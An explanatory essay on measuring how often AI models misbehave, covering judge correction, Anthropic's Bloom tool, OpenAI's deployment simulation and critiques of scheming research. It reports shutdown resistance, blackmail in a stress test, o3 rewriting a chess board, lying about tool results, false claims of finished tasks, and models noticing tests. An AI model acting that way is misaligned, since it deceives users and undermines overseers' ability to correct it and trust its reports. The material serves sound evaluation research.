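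$$\psi(x) = -\log(-\log P(b \mid x))$$

Let $S(\psi)$ be the fraction of prompts that score above $\psi$. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the upper tails of most distributions approach one of three forms. The method assumes the one known as Gumbel, for which

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

The evaluator fits this line to the ten highest scores and extends it to the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, where $n$ is the number of prompts expected in deployment.

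Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a probability of at least $10^{-3}$ of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-2}$. On a Gumbel line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here 2/3. One prompt in 10,000 should therefore reach $10^{-1.33}$, or about 5%, and one in 100,000 should reach $10^{-0.89}$, or about 13%. An evaluator who had tested 1,000 prompts and found none above 1% would expect a deployment of 100,000 prompts to include one that produces the behaviour about 13% of the time.

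The researchers tested this on older Claude models, with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. The first method's tendency to overestimate is fairly reassuring, because underestimates are more dangerous here.

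The forecast assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the deployment prompts, which may not be true if attackers adapt or users find new uses for the model. It also assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the data. Schwarzer and Niekum add that the test set must contain the kinds of prompt that will turn out worst. If some kind is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in deployment, the line describes only the other prompts.

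They checked the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, where the behaviour was starting the response with an offensive word. It underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models they tried. In one case, which they picked to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a set of 2,050. Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. This may help a developer, but not an evaluator who wants to describe a model as it is.

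### When the judge makes mistakes

A count is only as good as its labels, and these usually come from a judge model. The judge's sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone. If the true rate is $\theta$, the share of outputs that it flags will be

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which Lee and colleagues recommend for judge models:

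$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

If a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98% flags 3% of outputs, the corrected rate is (0.03 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or about 1.1%. In 10,000 outputs there would be about 114 true cases, and the judge would flag 102 of them. It would also wrongly flag 2% of the other 9,886, which is 198. So about two-thirds of the 300 flags would be wrong, even with a judge this accurate.

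This judge overestimates true rates below about 17% and underestimates those above it. False positives are the main problem for rare behaviours, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) also found for content moderation. If the true rate were 0.1%, the judge would flag about 2.1% of outputs. An evaluator looking for rare behaviour should therefore care more about specificity than about catching every case.

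An insensitive judge causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, describes a judge that detected only about a fifth of the known defect types. In one test it flagged nothing, and the correction can't produce a useful estimate from zero flags. The study concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge gives almost no information about the true rate.

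Evaluators also have to estimate sensitivity and specificity, normally by having people label some outputs. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + (1-\hat{\theta})^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat{\theta}^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

Here $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of human-labelled non-cases and cases. Suppose the 3% came from 10,000 outputs and people had labelled 100 of each. The standard error would be 1.6 points, more than the corrected rate, and judging more outputs would hardly reduce it. With 2,000 labelled non-cases, it would fall to 0.4 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set to find out which kind of label is more useful.

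Having an LLM judge rate the same item repeatedly is a poor substitute for human labels. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes.

A judge's accuracy can depend on which model it is judging, so a correction measured once may not suit every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an example from biology questions. The quantity $q_0+q_1-1$, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.38 when Mistral Large judged answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 when it judged answers from Gemma 3 12B. A shared correction divides by a single value of this quantity, so when the judge is poor, a small mismatch between that value and a model's true value causes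 a large error. In one of the paper's comparisons, the corrected result put the wrong model ahead with high confidence.

Clustering and judge error usually occur together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounted for both when it used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of reviewers' comments on scientific papers were similar. The researchers resampled whole papers 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sensitivity and specificity for the judge and using them to correct the estimated rate. They took the interval from the spread of the corrected rates. This method still assumed that the judge was equally accurate on all 65,704 pairs.

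### Bloom

Anthropic released a tool called Bloom in December 2025 that automates the whole process from a description of a behaviour to a rate. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe how it works. A researcher writes a configuration file, the seed, with a description of the behaviour, any example transcripts and the choice of models. Bloom then goes through four stages:

1. **Understanding.** A model reads the description and examples and writes a detailed account of what to measure and why.
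2. **Ideation.** A model writes scenarios designed to bring out the behaviour, each with a situation, a simulated user, a system prompt and an environment.
3. **Rollout.** A model plays the user and invents the results of any tools, while the tested model responds. The conversation ends when the behaviour has appeared or the turns run out.
4. **Judgment.** A judge model scores each transcript for the behaviour from 1 to 10, and another model writes a report on the whole set.

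A rollout counts as a case of the behaviour if it scores 7 or more, and the elicitation rate is the share of rollouts that do. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models on four behaviours: encouraging a user's delusions, carrying out secret sabotage when instructed to, resisting shutdown, and favouring themselves when acting as neutral judges. They generated three suites of 100 rollouts for each model and behaviour, using Claude Opus 4.1 in every evaluator role.

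Anthropic reported self-preservation rates of 10% for Claude Opus 4.5, 7% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 87% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.00 for encouraging delusions. Even if none of its 300 rollouts showed the behaviour, the upper 95% bound on its true rate would be about 1% on scenarios like these. The system prompt for the sabotage tests told the model to commit sabotage, so those figures, unlike the others, show whether a model can and will follow such an instruction, not whether it tends to sabotage unprompted.

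The published error bars are standard deviations across the three suites. Since each suite has new scenarios, the bars reflect differences between scenarios as well as between runs, which is better than rerunning one fixed set. But three suites give only a rough estimate of the spread, and all three use the same seed and evaluator model.

To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Opus's scores matched the human scores best at the very low and very high ends, which matters most when a threshold decides the result. Gupta and colleagues concede that the two Claude models may have done well partly because the team had refined the judge's instructions to address those models' mistakes.

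A high rank correlation doesn't give the sensitivity and specificity that the correction needs. A judge that scored every transcript one point too high would rank them almost perfectly but would push all the sixes over the threshold. Forty transcripts are also too few to establish that false positives are rare. If 20 of them were non-cases and the judge classified all 20 correctly, its false positive rate could still be as high as 14%.

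Gupta and colleagues tested whether Bloom could distinguish models with known quirks from an ordinary model. They made ten "model organisms" by giving a Claude model a system prompt that told it to behave oddly, for instance by flattering users or defending the moral worth of objects. They hid this prompt from the judge and compared each altered model with the ordinary one, using 50 rollouts per suite. Bloom separated the two for nine of the ten quirks. The rate of defending objects, for example, was near zero in the ordinary model and about 70% in the altered one. The exception was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. The test is good evidence that Bloom detects large differences in the right direction, but weaker evidence that its rates are accurate, since nobody knows how often a model told to defend objects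 really does so.

When Gupta and colleagues ran each scenario five times, scenarios with a high or low average score gave consistent results, while those in the middle varied a lot. This is partly inevitable, because an average near 1 or 10 leaves little room for variation. Small differences early in a conversation could also raise or lower the score of a mid-scoring scenario. Repeats are therefore most useful for mid-scoring scenarios. A suite with many of them has a lower within-scenario correlation than one in which every scenario always succeeds or always fails.

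The choice of evaluator models had a large effect. When four models wrote scenarios for testing political bias, GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral questions, Grok 4 wrote the most with a Democratic slant, and Kimi K2 wrote the most with a conservative slant. The model that ran the conversations also mattered. One of the quirks was becoming increasingly cheerful as a conversation went on. With the same scenarios and judge, the measured gap between the altered and ordinary models was only about 1 point when GPT-5 ran the conversations, but about 6 points when the other models did. An evaluator who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the quirk was almost absent.

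Rankings of models vary somewhat less across test settings than rates do. For self-preference, Anthropic's announcement says that the rankings of four Claude models stayed largely consistent across settings, with Sonnet 4.5 nearly always ranked least biased. The technical report's results for the other three are more mixed. Agreement between rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means no agreement, was 0.66 when the team varied the number of examples and 0.63 when they varied the conversation length, but only 0.38 when they varied how much the evaluator model reasoned.

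Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth to check the rates against, because "we generally don't know how prevalent any given behavior actually is". Comparing the rates with existing benchmarks can't verify them either, since those benchmarks use different scenarios and models are sensitive to the difference. Gupta and colleagues advise researchers always to cite a Bloom result with its seed. Even a perfectly measured elicitation rate would not show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because Bloom designs its scenarios to elicit the behaviour and its rollout model keeps trying until it succeeds or runs out of turns.

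## Choosing the prompts that a rate refers to

An evaluator who wants to know how often ordinary users will encounter a behaviour needs different prompts from Bloom's. Changing the prompts can change the measured rate much more than sampling error does. Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the reference class problem.

### The reference class problem

The nineteenth-century logician John Venn illustrated the problem with an invented example. Suppose the climate of Madeira harms nine out of ten English people who go to live there, but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. Both statistics apply to him, but one suggests that he should stay at home and the other that he should go. He also belongs to many other groups, each with its own frequency. Narrowing the group, for example to English people of his age with tuberculosis, leaves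 fewer people from whom to calculate a frequency, and eventually leaves only him.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations of probability all have their own variants of the reference class problem, which people usually regard as a problem for those who define probabilities as frequencies. So an evaluator doesn't obviously avoid the problem by saying that she is estimating a model's underlying tendency, or stating her own degree of belief, rather than reporting a frequency.

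The problem is easier for language models in one way, because an evaluator can send exactly the same prompt thousands of times, whereas John Smith can move to Madeira only once. So $P(b \mid x)$ is well defined for each exact prompt, and the problem arises only for the average rate $R(b)$, which is undefined until someone chooses $D$.

### One model, two rates

Suppose a model sometimes claims to have had real-life experiences, such as a childhood or a holiday. It does this in 0.1% of coding requests, 2% of requests for advice and 30% of requests for role-play. One company offers the model mainly to programmers, and another offers it in a general chat app. For every 10,000 requests, they would see:

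| Request | Rate | Programmers' share | Programmers' cases | Chat app's share | Chat app's cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.1% | 80% | 8 | 30% | 3 |
| Advice | 2% | 18% | 36 | 40% | 80 |
| Role-play | 30% | 2% | 60 | 30% | 900 |
| All | | 100% | 104 | 100% | 983 |

The two companies use the same model, but the first measures a rate of about 1% and the second about 10%. Even at the first company, most cases come from the 2% of requests that involve role-play.

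Whether an update counts as an improvement can also depend on the mix. Suppose a new version makes the claim in response to only 15% of role-play requests but 1% of coding requests. The first company's rate rises from 1.0% to 1.5% and the second's falls from 9.8% to 5.6%, so the two companies could correctly report opposite effects from the same update.

Publishing a rate for each category lets readers apply their own weights, but each category is itself a reference class, and the prompts within it can differ a great deal. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) had seven models play a game in which each of four players takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource. The prompt came with a number already filled in. One version described this number as the system's suggestion, and another told the model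 to select whatever number it preferred. The researchers measured how much more probability the model gave to the number when it was filled in. The same model could shift strongly towards it under one wording and hardly at all under another. They conclude that susceptibility depends on the combination of prompt and model. "Prompts with a suggested answer" would therefore be a poor category to summarise with a single rate.

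An evaluator has to stop dividing prompts into smaller categories at some point. Venn advised using a group as similar to the case as possible but still large enough to give stable statistics. For a model, that means splitting a category when the parts have clearly different rates and each part still has enough prompts to measure its rate.

### Where the prompts come from

The common sources of prompts answer different questions:

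| Source of prompts | Question that the rate answers |
|---|---|
| Recent traffic on a product | How often will its users meet the behaviour, if they go on using it as they do now? |
| Public chat logs | How often would it appear in conversations that volunteers once agreed to publish? |
| Generated scenarios, as in Bloom | How often does it appear in situations that someone thought might bring it out? |
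| Adversarial prompts | How often does it appear on prompts that someone chose because models fail on them? |

A developer who wants to fix a weakness has good reason to use adversarial prompts. If a behaviour occurs in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary replies, she would have to check about 10,000 replies to find one example. But adversarial prompts are a bad guide to how many users the weakness affects, because she has left out all the prompts on which nothing goes wrong. A hospital that wants to know what its own staff will experience may find that none of these sources is close enough to the questions its staff ask.

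Ordinary traffic seems the natural choice for predicting ordinary use, but a new model has no traffic before its release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes giving the new model conversations that people had with the old one.

### Deployment simulation

The technical paper, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, sets out five steps:

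1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any that matter to the list, settle on a judge prompt for each kind, and use the share of replies that the judge flags as the forecast.
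5. After the release, apply the same judge prompts to the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

In the notation used earlier, the forecast and the rate it is meant to predict are

$$\hat{R}(b) = \sum_x D_{\text{old}}(x)\, P_{\text{new}}(b \mid x) \qquad\qquad R(b) = \sum_x D_{\text{new}}(x)\, P_{\text{new}}(b \mid x)$$

Here $D_{\text{old}}$ is the distribution of conversations that people have with the old model, and $D_{\text{new}}$ is the distribution of conversations they will have with the new one. The two can differ because people ask a better model for different things. They also differ because the earlier replies in each sampled conversation came from the old model, so the new model is continuing from replies it didn't write.

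Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with the Thinking versions of four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which reason before answering. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned content, such as hate, help with violent crime, or encouraging delusions. The other nine included inventing facts, lying about what a tool had returned, and claiming to have finished a task when the model hadn't.

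Even this traffic was a selection, because the team used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team removed identifying information and left out temporary chats, business accounts, OpenAI's own employees, its programming tool Codex, API use, and every conversation with an attached file. People who choose temporary chats may well ask about different things. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the rates describe only the conversations that remained.

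### Forecasts and results

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a set of tests whose results OpenAI publishes for new models. These prompts are also real messages from users, but ones on which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of the Challenging Prompts about sexual content, while the rate in ordinary traffic was 0.11% of replies.

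The two rates often didn't rise and fall together, so a worse test result didn't reliably mean more misbehaviour after release. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of unsafe answers to Challenging Prompts about non-violent crime fell from 7.7% to zero, but in ordinary traffic it fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. The Challenging Prompts were collected from old failures, so their rate can't include new failures on other prompts.

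Among behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive models, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer on that topic in the test, so the test predicted no change, which counted as an error. Without extremism, the simulation would score 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 out of 10. The simulation's advantage would then be much smaller, but a test should lose points if it always returns zero for a behaviour whose real rate has risen fivefold.

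The forecasts of actual rates were reasonably close, with a median error of a factor of 1.5 according to OpenAI. A behaviour with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically get a forecast of about 15 or 7. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation was easier to achieve because the rates ran from less than 1 to more than 300 per 100,000. Any method that forecast low rates for extremism and high rates for invented facts would correlate well.

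A harder test is to compare the simulation with the assumption that nothing will change. This previous-rate baseline simply predicts that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation had a better score on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better, and the statistical test gave no support to the claim that it was more accurate (p = 0.66). Some of the forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies, show why:

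| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Inventing facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation almost exactly predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools, which the baseline could not have done. But the simulation predicted large falls in the last two behaviours, and both rose.

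Williams and colleagues put more weight on the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, where the simulation came closer than the baseline in 8. They reasonably argue that large changes matter most for a decision about release. However, choosing those cases guarantees that the baseline was wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in every one. On the 9 behaviours that changed less, the simulation came closer in only 3. Before a release, nobody knows which group a behaviour will fall into, so the comparison across all the behaviours is a better guide to how far a developer should trust a single forecast.

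The team registered its predictions and tests publicly before GPT-5.4 came out, but revised the predictions in April 2026, after the release and before looking at the results. It later corrected errors in the figures for both baselines. The comparison of forecast rates with Challenging Prompts then narrowly favoured the simulation (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say this shouldn't count as confirmation, because they had already seen the results when they made the correction.

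### The calculator error

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if the model had carried out a search. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as the simulation had predicted. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. This allowed them to split each forecast error into two factors:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

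The term $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ is the rate when GPT-5.4 continues conversations that people had with GPT-5.2, and $r(5.4)$ is its real rate after release. The first factor on the right shows the effect of using old conversations. The second compares simulated and real replies to the same population of conversations, so any difference must come from the simulated environment. (One factor can be above 1 and the other below 1, in which case they partly cancel.)

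Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects that the main cause was its sampling software, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT and has since been changed. So for a model with tools, copying the user's message exactly isn't enough to reproduce the prompt.

This is harder still for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on changing files and websites. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the results of the tool calls, using about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only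 access to network services. The original session helped partly because it included accidental failures, such as a lost connection, which often lead models to misbehave. When a judge model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing and up from 11.6% without these aids. The judge was GPT-5.4, so a more capable model might still find differences.

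### Rates that change while the model stays the same

Williams and colleagues also tracked the rates weekly while one model was in service. For the median behaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in service than it changed between that model and the next. The change between models was greater only for the behaviours with the largest variation.

A shift in what people ask could produce this. In the role-play example, if role-play grew from 2% to 5% of the first company's requests, replacing coding requests, the rate would almost double, from 1.0% to 1.9%. But OpenAI also updated its system prompts and made other adjustments during these periods, so we can't tell from the data how much of the variation came from users. Whatever the cause, "GPT-5.2's rate" should be reported with a date as well as a product. The finding is also a reason to sample only the most recent conversations,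 although the study drew on a longer period to get broader coverage.

### A public substitute

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's traffic, so Williams and colleagues tested whether they could use WildChat instead. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues had three newer models write the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

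The average error with WildChat was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would misbehave more were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which the judge needed to detect behaviours such as knowingly inventing a fact. Without the reasoning, the average error on such behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference was not statistically significant.

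WildChat is therefore accurate enough to distinguish a common problem from a rare one, but not to settle a close comparison between two models. It may also work better for OpenAI's models than for others, because its conversations are with earlier OpenAI models. Nobody has yet checked it against another company's traffic.

### Failures too rare for a traffic sample

Like all direct sampling, the simulation misses rare failures. OpenAI estimates that it can't detect those that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, as importance sampling does. That wouldn't help if a new model has abilities that none of the old conversations call on.

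The automatic search for new misbehaviour has passed only one test, and a rather easy one. It would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which the behaviour first appeared, but calculator hacking is fairly common, and it is the only new kind of misbehaviour the team knows of from that period. The simulation also covers only a single reply, so it would include a user slowly talking a model into something over many turns only if the old model had already gone along with the earlier turns. In preliminary experiments, though, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

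### When a test looks like a test

Prompts that match real use in subject can still give a misleading rate if the model can tell that it is being tested. Researchers call a model's recognition of a test "evaluation awareness". Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of conversations that it treats as real and 0.5% of those it treats as tests. If every prompt in a test suite looks like a test, the evaluator will measure about 0.5%, and a larger sample will make her more confident in that figure without bringing it closer to 4%. The error could also go the other way, since a model might treat an obviously fictional scenario as a request to play a villain.

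Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own conversations and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. For traditional tests, including programming, mathematics and alignment tests, the figures were between 98.9% and 100%. The model recognised these tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled involved schoolwork or people trying out the model.

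*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) objects to earlier research on whether models notice tests, arguing that a model's ability to classify a record when asked doesn't show that it notices a test while taking it. The paper compares that inference to claiming that an image classifier knows whether its own computer is indoors because it can sort indoor from outdoor photographs.

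A second measure used by Williams and colleagues partly answers the objection. A judge read the model's reasoning during each task and looked for explicit statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones, and 26.8% of runs on tests for scheming. But the last figure is itself an average over an arbitrary mix of tests. About 6,000 of the 10,000 runs came from one test about sabotaging safety evaluations, where the rate was 44%. In eight of the fifteen tests for scheming the rate was zero, although GPT-5.2, when asked, had labelled almost every run of those eight as an evaluation. The model may also have noticed that it was being tested without saying so in its reasoning.

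The third measure counted any reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader might want. It occurred in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of simulated ones and 62% of runs on the tests for scheming. The simulated conversations were close to the real ones on all three measures, which is probably the best argument for using real traffic even when it forecasts rates no better than a simple baseline. The evidence that awareness changes what models do is less direct. Judges read the reasoning and estimated how much it influenced the model's decisions, and their estimates were much higher for the alignment tests than for ordinary traffic.

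### Lessons from ape language research

Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, make a broader criticism of research on scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers collected such moments without working out how often they would happen by chance. Herb Terrace then recorded and counted everything his chimpanzee Nim signed, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

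Summerfield and colleagues also criticise the use of anecdotes, such as the widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and lied to him by claiming to be blind. They point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had used the website on the model's behalf. A single striking transcript has the same weakness as the water bird example, because the reader doesn't know how many dull ones there were.

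Summerfield and colleagues also object to contrived scenarios. In an experiment by Anthropic, a model acting as a company's assistant blackmailed an employee after reading about his affair in an email. The scenario closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure. They accept that the experiment shows what models can produce, but say it reveals little about how often models would do this in a less contrived setting.

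Even a rate measured over many runs depends on which prompts were used. In a study of chess against a strong computer opponent, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74% of games. Summerfield and colleagues accept the claim that o3 often cheats in this setting. But the 74% rate applies only to games against an opponent the model can hardly beat, on a computer where it can alter the board.

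A high rate also doesn't explain the behaviour. A model told to reach its goal at all costs and also to shut itself down may waver between the two instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suggest checking whether it wavers as much when the conflicting instructions are about which dessert to recommend. If it does, the experiment has measured how the model handles contradictory instructions, and the appearance of self-preservation comes from the scenario.

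Researchers who build such scenarios reply that a stress test is meant to check whether a behaviour can occur at all. If a developer claims, or safety reviewers assume, that a model never blackmails anyone, one reproducible counterexample refutes the claim, however unusual the prompt. Similarly, one collapse under a permitted load refutes the claim that a bridge is safe up to its limit. Anthropic had presented the blackmail experiment as a stress test, not as a picture of normal use, so on this view the scenario did not need to be representative.

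Summerfield and colleagues anticipate part of this reply and answer that a behaviour seen once may be an accident. A tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may have made a mistake, and only repetition can show whether he is cheating. Scenarios are easy to rerun with a language model, so this is a good reason to repeat one before publishing the result, but it doesn't count against a result that has held up over many reruns. They add that a model which can scheme but doesn't tend to is less dangerous, because people can tell it what to do. That is true of a model that follows instructions reliably, but it is less reassuring if the person giving the instructions means harm.

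The two sides are mostly discussing different claims. The criticism weakens statements that models "readily" scheme, or tend to, when the evidence is a few scenarios built to produce scheming. It doesn't weaken the narrower claim that a particular model will blackmail someone in a particular situation, which is the only claim the reply supports.

Someone deciding whether to release a model usually wants to know whether the failure will happen to anybody. That depends on how often the dangerous situation arises, multiplied by how often the model fails in it. Suppose a situation like the one in the blackmail experiment came up once in a million agent sessions, and the model resorted to blackmail half the time. A simulation of 100,000 sessions would almost certainly contain no blackmail, but 100 million real sessions would produce about 50 cases. The stress test can estimate how often the model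 fails in the situation, provided that its scenario is close enough to the real one. Estimating how often the situation arises requires searching records of real use for it, including sessions where no model misbehaved.

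## Whether a model has a default or natural behaviour

Every rate discussed so far describes a model together with some set of prompts. An evaluator might hope to avoid choosing prompts by finding out what the model does when nothing influences it. People seem to have something like this in mind when they call a model cautious "by default" or "naturally" wordy, and put anything else it does down to a user or operator. The idea rests on three premises:

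1. There is some condition in which nothing interferes with the model.
2. In that condition, the model behaves in a stable way.
3. Its behaviour there explains its behaviour elsewhere, once we add the effects of whatever interferes.

Stability alone would not make a behaviour useful as a default. Suppose a model nearly always continues an empty prompt with a cooking recipe. This behaviour is stable, and perhaps nothing is interfering with it, but it would not help a hospital predict how the model will answer questions about medicines.

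### Natural states in biology

People once explained the differences between organisms in this way, holding that each species has a natural form and that its members differ from one another because something interferes. The philosopher Elliott Sober (1980), in *Evolution, Population Thinking, and Essentialism*, calls this the natural state model and traces it to Aristotle. In Aristotle's physics, a heavy object moves towards its natural place at the centre of the universe unless something gets in the way. In his biology, offspring take after their father unless something disturbs the process, so he explained all other offspring, including daughters, by some interference.

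This view predicts variation wherever there is interference, so the existence of variation doesn't refute it. Newton's mechanics kept a version of the view, in which an object with no force acting on it moves in a straight line at constant speed, and the theory specifies what each force changes. Sober objects that modern theories of biological variation contain no such baseline. Geneticists can describe what a genotype produces in a given environment, but genetics doesn't single out any environment as the one without interference.

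Sober also describes how nineteenth-century statisticians gave up the model. Adolphe Quetelet had treated the average man as the type that nature was aiming at, with real people scattered around it like an astronomer's imperfect measurements of a star. Francis Galton later treated the differences between people as facts in their own right, and used the variation in one generation to explain the variation in the next. Sober holds that a population concept can be legitimate because of its connections to other population concepts, even if nobody can define it in terms of individual organisms. By the same reasoning, the spread of an AI model's answers can be useful to know even when no single answer represents them.

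### The norm of reaction

A norm of reaction covers all of a genotype's environments and gives none of them special status. Here are invented heights, in centimetres, for two genotypes of a plant:

| | Dry soil | Moist soil | Waterlogged soil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype A | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Genotype B | 35 | 40 | 45 |

Genotype A grows taller in moist soil and B grows taller in the other two, so neither is simply the taller genotype. The average across the three soils favours B, at 40 cm to 33. If 80% of the plants grow in moist soil and 10% in each of the others, the average favours A, at 45 cm to 40. (This is the reference class problem again.)

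Water affects plant A's growth as much as drought does, so the 50 cm it reaches in moist soil isn't its height free of outside influence. Removing soil, water and light wouldn't reveal such a height either, because the plant would die. If we call 50 cm A's natural height and say that bad soil stunts it, we are treating moist soil as the standard because A does well there, or perhaps because the species usually grows there.

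In 1974 the geneticist Richard Lewontin used norms of reaction to criticise attempts to divide the causes of a trait into genetic and environmental shares. Such shares hold only for the genotypes and environments studied, just as Haase and colleagues' shares of variance depended on their choice of prompts.

### What an uninfluenced model could be

The idea of a condition without interference might work for language models even though it fails for plants. An evaluator can run a model without a system prompt, with almost no prompt at all, or in the form it had before its developer made it into an assistant. Each of these could count as the condition without interference.

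Developers first train a model to predict a very large amount of text (pretraining), then train it further to act as a helpful assistant (post-training). Even the pretrained model reflects its developer's choices, because the developer selected the text it learned from. It also continues whatever text it receives, whether a legal contract or a teenager's diary, so its output depends on the prompt an evaluator chooses.

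*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) provides some evidence about what post-training changes. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", mostly eight times each and without a system prompt. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers about trees, and "serendipity" made up 46% of the answers when the prompt was just to pick a word.

Parikh also tested OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developer publishes a copy after each stage of training. The pretrained copy never picked "serendipity" in 199 valid answers. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses, "serendipity" became its most common choice, at 14%. Two further stages of post-training reduced this to 7% and then 2%. Choosing this word therefore isn't natural for OLMo if natural behaviour means what the pretrained model does, and is merely uncommon if it means what the finished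 model does.

Other preferences already existed in the pretrained models. For each category, Parikh took the most popular answers among the 105 models, about six on average, and checked which of them the pretrained models assigned the highest probability. The overall favourite came first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. So fine-tuning seems to create some preferences and make other, existing ones easier to see.

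Pretraining also leaves much of a model's typical behaviour undetermined. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 come from the same pretraining run, but their most common answers differ in 40 of the 96 categories, so an evaluator would have to test both even with complete knowledge of the pretrained model.

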